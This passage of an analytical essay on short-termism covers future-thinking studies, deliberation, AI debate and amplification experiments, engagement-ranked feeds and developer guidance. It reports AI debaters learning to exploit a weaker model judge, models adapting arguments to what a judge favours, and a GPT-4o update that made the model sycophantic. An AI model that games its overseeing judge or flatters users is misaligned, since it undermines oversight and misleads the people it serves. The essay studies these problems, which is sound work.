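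Writing about just any vivid event does not seem to be enough to lengthen people's time horizons. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) had participants recall specific events from their past. In the first experiment, this reduced discounting on one common measure but not on another. In the third, it reduced discounting no more than the comparison conditions did.

For the board, it matters more whether the change lasts and whether people act on it. Epstein, Paluch and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of 6‑month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting, weight loss*, studied 64 adults with prediabetes (blood sugar that is high but not yet in the diabetic range). All joined a six-month weight-loss programme. From week seven, 31 also practised imagining their future. They described positive events at seven dates, from one month to ten years away, and a phone app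 reminded them to picture these events up to three times a day. The other 33 used the app to report on recent decisions.

The trained group came to discount the future less, both when they had their descriptions in front of them (p = 0.0035) and when they didn't (p = 0.048). The second result only just reaches the usual threshold, but it is more interesting because it suggests that people can make a habit of looking ahead. However, weight, blood sugar and physical activity improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The last assessment was at six months, when the programme was ending, so we can't tell from the trial whether the change would have lasted without the reminders.

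*Does episodic future thinking repair immediacy bias at home* (2020) shows a similar pattern. At home, discounting fell by about 9 percent among people who imagined the future and rose by about 6 percent in the comparison group. But the exercise did not change their choices in a food-purchasing task or their eating when food was unlimited. By contrast, the review *It will be worth it, in the end* describes a study in which people ate fewer calories in a food court. Rösch and colleagues also found more patient health choices overall, with an average effect of 0.39, though nearly all of it came from people prone to impulsive choices.

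These experiments also measure impatience on a very different scale from the board's. If the euros stand for utility, someone who prefers 5 now to 10 in two months has a yearly discount rate of at least 6,300 percent. The board, with its steady 10 percent rate, would always wait for the 10. It would hold the feature back only if its rate fell to about 4.1 percent. Someone with that rate would also wait for the 10, so choices like these cannot distinguish a 4.1 percent rate from a 10 percent rate.

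### Facts, viewpoints and weights

Group deliberation can change a verdict in more ways than private imagination can. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of citizens, let them study and discuss an issue, and survey them again. A citizens' assembly usually also agrees on recommendations. If support for a carbon tax or for paying down public debt rises between the two surveys, participants may have learned that future harm is more likely than they thought, started to see the matter from the viewpoint of the people who will suffer it, or come to give later outcomes more weight.

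A vote before and after cannot separate these effects. In the launch case, let $p$ be the board's estimate of the chance that trust will collapse, $\lambda$ the weight it gives to customers' losses compared with its own, and $w$ the weight it gives to year ten compared with today. The loss then counts as

$$150 \times p \times \lambda \times w$$

If all three are 0.85, the loss counts as about 92, and the board launches. Raising any one of them to 1 brings the loss to about 108, and the board does not launch. An observer who saw only the two votes might think the discussion had made the board more patient, when the board had only read a better forecast.

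Before and after the discussion, researchers could also ask the board what it forecasts, what it would decide if the loss in year ten fell on the board itself, and what it would decide if the customers' loss came next year. Comparing the answers would show which of the three had changed.

Distrust can also look like impatience. Suppose a voter must give up 100 now for a flood wall that will save them 150 in ten years. At a 3 percent annual discount rate, the benefit is worth 111.6 today, so the voter should support the wall. If they see only an 80 percent chance that the government will build it properly, the expected benefit is worth 89.3, and they will oppose it. An economist who overlooked the distrust would infer a discount rate of about 5.3 percent. Asking this voter to reflect on the importance of the future would not change their mind, because they already care about it. A government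 with a better record of keeping promises might. Surveys that find weak support for long-term policies therefore need to measure trust as well as patience.

### When discussion goes wrong

Talking things over can leave a group worse off even when everyone wants the same thing. In *When Does Deliberating Improve Decisionmaking?*, McCubbins and Rodriguez ran laboratory experiments in which participants had the same incentives and would all have gained by sharing what they knew. But when speaking and listening had a cost, deliberation reduced the group's total welfare. The group did much better when one participant knew the subject and the others could learn from them. The experiments did not test time horizons, but they suggest that discussion helps a board that lacks foresight mainly when one of its members can make the forecast. AI assistants could supply that knowledge cheaply, though board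 members would still have to find time to take it in.

The problem is worse when people want different things. The political scientist Shapiro (2017) argues in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* that rules meant to encourage agreement give power to whoever has the strongest preferences and the most resources. A stubborn juror with plenty of time can hold out until the others give in. In 2009, several centrist Republican senators in the United States showed interest in legislation to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, but they withdrew when activists threatened to run challengers against them. The activists didn't need to persuade the senators that the future mattered less. In 2011, Congress tried to force a budget compromise by scheduling 1.1 trillion dollars of automatic spending cuts over eight years, but the parties didn't compromise, the cuts took effect, and each party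 blamed the other. These examples illustrate Shapiro's argument but don't show how often deliberation fails.

Shapiro points out that deliberative polls and citizens' juries have no power to decide anything. That may protect them from capture, but it gives governments little reason to listen. He also mentions a doubt about whether people's opinions after such exercises are better than their earlier ones or just different. A rise in support for long-term policy shows improvement only if one already assumes that the long-term view is better.

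He prefers argument, in which each side tries to win, to deliberation, in which people look for agreement. AI debate is closer to argument, and holdouts can't block it because nobody has to concede. HCH is protected against holdouts because copies of one person have the same interests, so no copy gains by wearing down the rest. But a group that starts out leaning one way may hear mostly reasons to go further in that direction, and a thousand copies of a board that likes the launch would all start out leaning the same way.

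### What HCH and debate could reproduce

Learning facts is the easy part. A copy or a debater could correct a forecast much as an expert in an assembly does.

Taking another person's viewpoint is harder to reproduce. An assembly can invite the customers, or appoint a member to speak for people who will be alive later. The board in an HCH tree could assign one copy to speak for the customers of year ten, but that copy would know only what the board imagines those customers would mind, and would care about it only as much as the board does. HCH also doesn't require the board to appoint a spokesperson. In a debate, an opponent will speak for the customers only if such arguments can persuade the board.

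Changing how much weight people give the future raises a different difficulty. Imagining an episode worked better than thinking about the future in general terms, so the copy at the top would probably have to do the imagining itself, not just read a report that year ten deserves more weight. Epstein and colleagues' participants practised for months, while each copy has a few days at most. Amplification could partly avoid this by using a human who had already practised, but whoever chose this human would be deciding in advance that patience is desirable.

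In a debate, both sides can use vivid scenes. The side arguing to hold can describe a customer who is still loyal in year ten, and the side arguing to launch can describe tomorrow's celebration. The experiments on future thinking help participants picture only the later outcome, so their results may not apply to a judge who hears both sides.

### Testing what someone would think

The claim that the board would hold back after enough reflection is about a process that nobody can complete, because there is always another argument to hear. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2019) proposes a way to test such claims. In this framework, advisers should base recommendations on a client's *deliberated judgment*, the claims the client would consider well-founded after weighing all relevant arguments.

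The client's own standards decide which arguments succeed. One argument *trumps* another if the client thinks it makes the other ineffective. Since the client's view of this can change with their mood or with what they have recently heard, Cailloux and Meinard call an argument *decisive* only if the client would never consider it trumped, whatever their state of mind. Writing $S$ for the set of all arguments and $D$ for the decisive ones, a claim $t$ is *justifiable* if

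$$\exists s \in D \subseteq S \ \text{ such that } s \text{ supports } t$$

A claim is *untenable* if, for every argument in its favour, some decisive argument always trumps it. The deliberated judgment consists of all the justifiable claims. In one example, someone expects rain because the forecast predicts it, then recalls that forecasts are often wrong. A fuller argument, which adds that forecasts are right more often than wrong, could be decisive because it already answers the objection.

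To test a claim, the adviser builds a model of how the client would argue and questions the client about it. The model must pass three checks:

- The client agrees that the model's arguments support the claims it uses them for.
- Whenever the client thinks a counterargument defeats one of those arguments, the model has a reply that the client thinks defeats the counterargument.
- Whenever there is an argument for a claim that the model rejects, the model has a counterargument that the client thinks defeats it.

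An adviser might predict, for example, that the 10 percent board would come to reject the launch. The board argues that it cares less about the loss because it is ten years away. The adviser replies that a harm is no smaller for coming later. If the board agrees that this defeats its argument, the prediction survives so far. If the board answers, as Parfit's Proximus would, that it knows this and cares less anyway, the adviser needs another reply. If the board accepts none, the prediction is wrong. The opposite prediction, that the board would stick to its rate, is tested in the same way. This is fairer than letting each side appeal to an unspecified process of reflection.

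Cailloux and Meinard prove that under certain conditions, any model that passes the test captures the client's deliberated judgment exactly. No argument may have infinitely many counterarguments, and chains of counterarguments may not go on forever or loop. Adding a decisive reply to an objection must be able to repair an argument. And if the client sometimes thinks one argument defeats another and sometimes doesn't, something must be able to defeat the first argument. They call these conditions "quite heroic" and prove a second version of the result that places weaker conditions on a smaller set of arguments, provided that set covers everything relevant to the topic.

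The last condition matters for the present-biased board. On launch day, but not in January, the thought that the 100 is available now defeats the case for holding back. If no argument could ever defeat that thought, the board would violate the condition and the theorem would not apply. An adviser can also treat the condition as a rule and ask the board to promise beforehand not to let its mood change its mind. Cailloux and Meinard accept that a client may later regret such a promise, in which case the process fails.

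In practice, the adviser knows only some of the arguments, and an argument nobody has thought of could overturn the result. A trained debater might find it, but even a perfect search for arguments might not produce a single verdict. Cailloux and Meinard allow incompatible claims to both be justifiable, so both "launch" and "hold back" could belong to the board's deliberated judgment.

It is also unclear how the framework should treat imagination. Cailloux and Meinard count anything that can support a claim as an argument, so a vivid description of year ten might qualify. But if the description works by changing the board's mood, it is the kind of influence the board would promise to resist. The person running the test would have to decide whether the board had responded to a good argument or to a change in mood.

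## Whether debate moves judges away from their prior commitments

Several debate experiments recorded what the judges believed before they heard the arguments. These experiments are the closest evidence on whether the hold side could win over a board that already favours the launch. But the debates were mostly about facts, whereas launching counts as short-termist by an outside standard on which the 150 outweighs the 100.

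### Judges who lacked information

Early experiments gave debaters information the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates, and the difference was larger when the debaters were more skilled. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with language models. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive.

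*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

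All these questions had known answers, and a judge who has never seen the text has few prior opinions to give up. A board that has never heard of the 150 is in a similar position, but the 10 percent board has already read the forecast and made up its mind.

### Judges who already had a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. They first decided whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They then either watched two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debate the claim or questioned a single copy that argued for a randomly chosen side. After three rounds they answered again. The table shows the percentage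 of correct answers before and after, from 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, mainstream judges gained 15.2 points from debate and sceptical judges gained 4.7. Those figures are margins over the single adviser, and the 4.7-point margin could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Each group improved by about 7 points from before the debate to after it.

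The published rates imply that about 45 percent of initially wrong answers became right after a debate, compared with about 46 percent after a session with a single adviser, so debate was no better at correcting mistakes. Debate did better overall because it misled fewer of the judges who started with the right answer, about 15 percent compared with about 31 percent for the single adviser. Among judges who disagreed with a single adviser, 75 percent were persuaded when the adviser was right and 51 percent when the adviser was wrong.

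After a debate, judges corrected 62 percent of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, but only 33 percent of those they had held with high confidence. If boards behave similarly, the hold side is least likely to persuade a board that is sure of its view.

It is also unclear whether anyone's general outlook changed. The sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their outlook did not determine how well they judged individual claims. A sceptic could learn that surgical masks work better than cloth ones and remain just as sceptical about vaccines.

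In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a change of mind carries over to related questions. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific developments that most people know little about. For instance, someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would tend to think that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic flights in the 1970s, when in fact it banned supersonic passenger flights.

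Among people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among those who heard from a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its rise may be a return to chance. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 49 to 67 percent, so they may have been guessing. This is weak evidence that debate changes people's outlook as well as their answer to the question debated.

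In another experiment, the prior commitment was trust in the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the AI was usually right, and its own answer was correct on three of each person's four questions. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the AI. This group moved less toward the AI's answer than the others, but was not significantly more accurate (73 against 69 percent, while the AI alone scored 75). The group did better on the questions the AI got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Reading both sides seems to have made people defer less to the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

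### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so an observer could check whether a change of mind was an improvement. Carro and colleagues (2026) avoided value questions for this reason. They point out that a debate about values might shift people's beliefs without improving their judgment.

One part of the launch decision, the forecast of lost trust, does have a correct answer. Researchers could score the forecast by waiting ten years, or they could use past launches whose results they already know. If the board put the chance of losing trust at 20 percent and the true figure were 95 percent, these experiments suggest that a debate would have a fair chance of correcting the error. They provide very little evidence about how debate would affect the board's weight of 0.386 for year ten.

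The condition that Elasky and colleagues identified makes this gap harder to close. A debater may know far more than the board about customers and remember the board's past decisions better. But it is unclear what it would mean for a debater to know better than the board how much the board should care about year ten. Sidgwick and Rawls thought this could be known, but nobody could score an experiment by their standard without first settling their dispute with Hume.

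*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In one format, the judge ruled on each question 24 times, with different debaters and the arguments in different orders, and picked the same side about 85 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs decided many of these verdicts, but one side may usually have had the better case. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not record the judge's own view beforehand. The judge was less consistent, at 78 percent, when it heard only one adviser, perhaps because two opposing cases partly cancel out and leave the judge with its original view.

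The same experiment tested how debaters adapt to a judge. Before choosing a side, each model read a description of the judge that conflicted with the model's own earlier answers. For example, one model that put duty ahead of retribution read that its judge was vindictive. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, but they rarely departed from their earlier answers when they read no such description. Nobody had trained them to win debates, yet they already favored the judge's views, as one would expect of debaters before the 10 percent board, where both sides may end up recommending the launch.

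### Good reasons and persuasive skill

If a debate persuades the 10 percent board to hold the feature back, the board may have changed its mind because it heard a good reason or because a debater was very skilled at persuasion.

AI systems can now persuade people better than expert humans can in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did no better, and in a separate experiment AI raised more money for charity than they did.

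The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could barely tell who was misleading them. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the other party had lied.

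The listeners may still have been rational. Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a reason, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Either would be a respectable way to change one's mind if the claims were true. But people might also just take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

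Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This matters for debate because developers would normally record the judge's verdict as soon as the arguments end, when the influence is greatest. A system trained on those verdicts would learn from opinions that the judges would mostly give up within a year.

Nobody argued back in these conversations. A debate should give the judge some protection, because an opponent can expose false claims and write just as fast, but how much depends on what the judge already believes. In experiments from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded unsure people equally well whether they argued for true or false answers. Arguments for false answers did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth. A judge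 who has never thought about how much outcomes ten years away should count has no such confidence.

When an argument changes a judge's mind, the new verdict should depend on that argument. If the board holds back because a debater reported that similar launches drove customers away, it should reconsider on learning that the report was false. It should also reach the same verdict if it reads the argument in two dull paragraphs by a weaker writer. If the verdict survives the loss of its reasons, or changes when the argument is presented less skilfully, the debater's persuasive skill was probably the main cause.

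### What researchers could measure instead

An experiment could start with two groups of judges, one with a 3 percent annual discount rate and one with a 10 percent rate. Researchers would ask each judge for the largest cost they would accept today to prevent a loss of 100 in ten years. The first group would accept about 74 and the second about 39. (With real money, the researchers would also have to allow for interest.) All the judges would then hear debates about the launch and answer the same question again.

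The researchers could also vary who speaks last, as Kovařík and Carey suggest, because speaking order can influence the judge. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the model judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of debaters.

They could also question the judges again several weeks later, as Hackenburg and colleagues did after several months. It would help to ask twice, first without a reminder and then after the judge has reread the debate. A judge who has drifted back to 39 but returns to 70 on rereading may have forgotten a good argument, while one who rereads the argument and cannot see why it was persuasive has given evidence against it.

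Agreement between judges who started with different views would be more informative than either group's verdict alone. Suppose the impatient judges move from 0.39 to 0.60 and the patient ones from 0.74 to 0.70. The gap has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.10, but the groups still disagree about the launch, because the loss counts as 90 for the impatient judges and 105 for the patient ones. The judges should answer separately, because those in the minority may give way if the group has to agree. In 2026, Carro and colleagues put three copies of one language model on a panel and required them to agree. Copies in the minority changed their answer 54 percent of the time and copies in the majority 5 percent, whether or not the majority was right.

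Judges might also converge because the same skilled debater pushed them all the same way. Researchers could check this by having the debaters argue for a position with no sensible defence, such as giving less weight to losses in even-numbered years. If the judges converged on that as well, their agreement about year ten would mean little.

A final test is whether the judge also applies the new weight to other decisions. If a judge holds back the feature but still refuses to spend 50 on repairs that would prevent a loss of 100 in ten years, the judge has changed their verdict on the feature but not the priority behind it.

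If the impatient judges passed all these tests, that would be good evidence that debate can change settled priorities. It would not prove the new weight correct, because a patient judge who came to discount at 10 percent could pass the same tests.

### Judges that are themselves language models

Developers often use language models as judges because people are slow and expensive. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, people made 507 of the judgments and models made more than 75,000. Debate did not help the models as reliably as it helped people. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. When they gave it the true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 percent. In both cases, debate moved the model further toward the belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given false beliefs,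 improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. The researchers told the models both to take a perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

A model judge might also bring its own time preference. Researchers usually measure this with the same kind of money choices that they give people. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted later money more steeply than people do, over delays from one month to fifty years. Its discount function is *hyperbolic*:

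$$U(x,d) = \frac{x}{1+kd}$$

where $x$ is the reward, $d$ the delay and $k$ the strength of discounting. Those models are now old. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, include discounting in a wider study of models' preferences, which they argue form coherent value systems.

Later evidence casts doubt on whether every model has a steady discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on choices between sums of up to about $85. Waiting should become less attractive as the delay grows and more attractive as the reward grows. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not follow this pattern. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's preferences are stable across contexts before comparing them with people's, since standard discount functions may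 not describe AI systems well.

Even a steady discount rate might not be a preference in the ordinary sense. In one exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between receiving a few cents soon and 20 cents in four weeks. When asked how it knew what it would prefer, it replied that it had no preferences about money and had estimated a typical human's impatience. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but if this one was right, a board that used the model as a judge would get the discount rate of an average participant in economics experiments.

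Suppose the patient board, which discounts at 3 percent a year, delegates the launch debate to a judge with a hyperbolic $k$ of 0.1 a year. The judge values the loss of 150 in year ten at 75 and approves the launch, although the board would value the loss at 111.6 and hold back. The same judge would reject a launch planned for more than ten years ahead, because hyperbolic discounting reverses preferences as the launch date approaches. The judge's decisions therefore reflect a time horizon that neither the board nor anyone who has reflected on the matter holds.

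The board could instruct the judge to use a 3 percent rate. That would fix the arithmetic, but the verdict would show only what follows from that rate, not whether the board would keep it after hearing the debate. To predict that, the judge would have to imitate how the board changes its mind, and models are not yet known to do this well. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and beliefs of individual participants, it agreed with their post-debate verdicts 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent without those details and 50 percent expected by chance.

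Debaters can also learn to exploit a model judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, which the researchers could detect because the problems had known answers. If debaters learned to exploit a judge's impatience in a debate about the launch, there would be no known answer to check its verdict against.

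## Whose reflection is consulted, and on what question

If a board uses a language model biased toward short-term results to judge a debate about a launch, the verdict will reflect the model's time horizon. A human judge has a time horizon too, and the wording of the question can impose another. For example, a judge asked whether a feature will raise revenue by March has no reason to consider its effects ten years later, however long the debate lasts.

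In this section, a choice is short-termist if the people it later harms would, after reflection, judge the near-term gain too small to justify that harm. Those people may not include the principal.

### Three questions about one launch

Suppose the feature is an autoplay video feed. Customers watch longer, the company sells more advertising, and over ten years many customers come to resent the evenings they spent watching. The board could ask an amplified overseer or a debate judge any of three questions.

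An overseer with enough assistants could answer the question "Does the feature raise this quarter's revenue?" almost perfectly, by running a trial on a few thousand customers and correcting for the season. The overseer would find that it does, by 100. In a debate on this question, an opponent could correctly bring up the lost trust, but a good judge would disregard it as irrelevant. If the company asks nothing else about its features, better oversight could even speed up the drift, because the company would get better at finding features that raise revenue.

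If the question is whether the launch serves the company, the assistants now have a reason to look for the 150. The 3 percent board would conclude that it does not, and the 10 percent board that it does. The answer also depends on whether "the company" means today's shareholders or those of year ten.

*Would the people affected endorse it?* On this question, the lost evenings count even if they never cost the company anything. Suppose the company found a way to make customers blame their own weak will instead of the feed. Customers would lose just as many evenings, but the 150 would disappear, and even the 3 percent board would correctly conclude that launching serves the company.

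Asking about everyone affected doesn't guarantee a long view. A shareholder who plans to sell next year would endorse the launch, and nobody can ask the people who will become customers in year nine. Someone has to decide who counts and what to do when those people disagree. But the question about revenue excludes the long view from the start, and no amount of reflection on that question will bring the 150 back into consideration.

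### Four people to consult

HCH, amplification and debate all extend the judgment of whoever they consult. For the launch, that could be at least four different people.

| Person consulted | Part in the launch | What more reflection would bring out |
|---|---|---|
| End user | A customer who watches the feed | What the customer wants for their own evenings |
| Deploying company | The board that decides on the launch | What the board wants for the company, at its own discount rate |
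| AI developer | The firm that trains the AI and sets its rules | What the developer thinks a good assistant should do |
| Hired rater | Someone the developer pays to compare AI answers | What the developer's instructions imply for this case |

Developers who need thousands of judgments will probably hire raters. A rater loses nothing if an answer harms customers ten years later, and may never learn what happened to them. With more time and help, raters would get better at applying their instructions, so training would largely track the considered preferences of whoever wrote those instructions. The raters' own priorities affect their judgments where the instructions leave a gap. For example, "Choose the more helpful answer" doesn't specify whether the answer should help tonight or next year.

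### Why engagement data mislead

Companies often consult users without asking them anything, by recording what they click and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this can fail even when a company wants only to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

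In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each video, there is a probability $q$ that the forward-looking side still wants more. There is also a probability $p$ that the video hooks the impulsive side, in which case the user watches the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's *moreishness*. While the forward-looking side is interested, a video is worth $\bar{v}$ to it on average. Every video also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The average session length $T$ and the average value of a session $S$ are then

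$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user wants to be on the platform. The second covers the time after that, when the user would like to stop but keeps watching. If $S$ would be negative, the forward-looking side stays off the platform, and both values are zero. In the table, $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$.

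| Content | Average session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original ($q$ = 0.9, $p$ = 0) | 10 videos | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer ($q$ = 0.929, $p$ = 0) | 14 videos | 14 |
| More moreish ($q$ = 0.9, $p$ = 0.8) | 14 videos | 6 |
| Still more moreish ($q$ = 0.9, $p$ = 0.9) | 19 videos | 1 |
| Slightly beyond that ($q$ = 0.9, $p$ = 0.92) | 0 videos | 0 |

A company that sees only session lengths cannot tell the two kinds of 14-video session apart, although one leaves the user better off and the other worse off. If it keeps making content more moreish, sessions lengthen until users get no value from them, at which point users suddenly quit.

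Moreishness isn't always bad, because people may also enjoy the content that hooks them. If $\bar{v} = 2 + 0.4p$, the best $p$ for the user is 0.5, which raises the value of a session from 10 to 11. A company that maximised session length would set $p$ far higher.

Changing the principal alone would not fix this. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that worked purely for the user would have the same problem if it could learn only from the user's behaviour. Their model is theoretical and doesn't show how often real platforms are in the bad rows of the table. It also treats the forward-looking side's preferences as the person's actual ones, so Callender's doubts about always siding with the plan apply here too.

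### What users do and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether what people engage with on a real platform differs from what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) and collected two sets of posts for each user. One set was the first ten posts the user would have been shown by Twitter's algorithm, which predicts what people will engage with. The other was the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it, without knowing which set it came from.

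Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Users also liked its posts slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less than those in the comparison set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking also showed them more posts hostile to their political opponents or to their own side, by 0.24 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to users' preferences mainly in politics, where people react to things they would rather not see.

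Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten posts each user had rated highest, and it was less angry and less partisan. However, the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People on the other side might have objected, but nobody had asked them. A version that broke ties against hostile posts greatly reduced hostility without showing users more of their own side, but it added a goal the users had not stated. Each feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

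A survey answer, like a click, expresses a momentary preference rather than a considered one. The users answered after reading a single post, with no time to think it over and nobody to argue with. Their answers still express a different preference from their clicks, and probably a slightly more thoughtful one.

Different kinds of engagement can reflect different values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. The correlation was −0.150 for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

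The researchers suspect that replies partly explain the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted mostly fitted their values, but people also reply to posts that annoy them, and X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a slight match. No experiment has yet tested whether replies contribute to the mismatch. If they do, X could bring its feed closer to what users value just by giving likes more weight than replies.

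### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how fresh the model's data were. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes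 over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

People rate an answer moments after reading it, when agreement feels good and before its consequences appear. But OpenAI did not publish what the same users thought of those answers a month later. The episode clearly shows that users' quick ratings differed from the company's own view on reflection. The users themselves would probably have changed their minds, but that is an inference.

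### When the principal doesn't want the answer

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model had scored well on the company's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later described as the wrong call. The testers had not identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone, so OpenAI did not ignore a clear finding. Still, it put users' quick reactions, which it could measure, ahead of the testers' slower judgment, which it couldn't. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on the strength of such judgments even when the trial results look good.

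This is an instance of the *uptake problem*, in which reflection cannot correct a principal who never asks for it or who overrules the result. Suppose full reflection would stop eight out of ten harmful launches. If the board commissions it for half of the launches and accepts the result three quarters of the time, only three will be stopped. Even that figure assumes the board picks its cases at random. A board that expects an unwelcome answer has a reason to ask about revenue instead, or not to ask at all.

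The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people will most often refuse advice where it matters most. People correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, so the errors left for AI to point out will tend to be the ones they are most attached to. If AI systems reported that wild animal suffering was enormously important, most people would probably carry on as before, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. The post gives no data for this. Customers or a regulator could commission the reflection, but they would need some power over the launch to make the board act on it.

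### A developer's written answer

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) names three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic, which develops it; *operators*, mostly companies that build products on it; and users. Claude should attend to what its principals ask for now and to the goals behind the request. With users, it should also give weight to their long-term flourishing. Anthropic observes that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests "to their long-term detriment", and gives media optimised for engagement as an example. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they are better off for it and not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude is fine if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection"; someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it.

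Claude would weigh the customers' long-term interests differently depending on their role. If the board, as an operator, asked Claude to write the code for the autoplay feed, Claude could voice concerns, but it should respect reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. The customers would then be third parties, and Claude should consider their interests but would not represent them. A customer who talked to Claude inside the company's app would be a user, and Claude should care whether the app was good for them in the long run.

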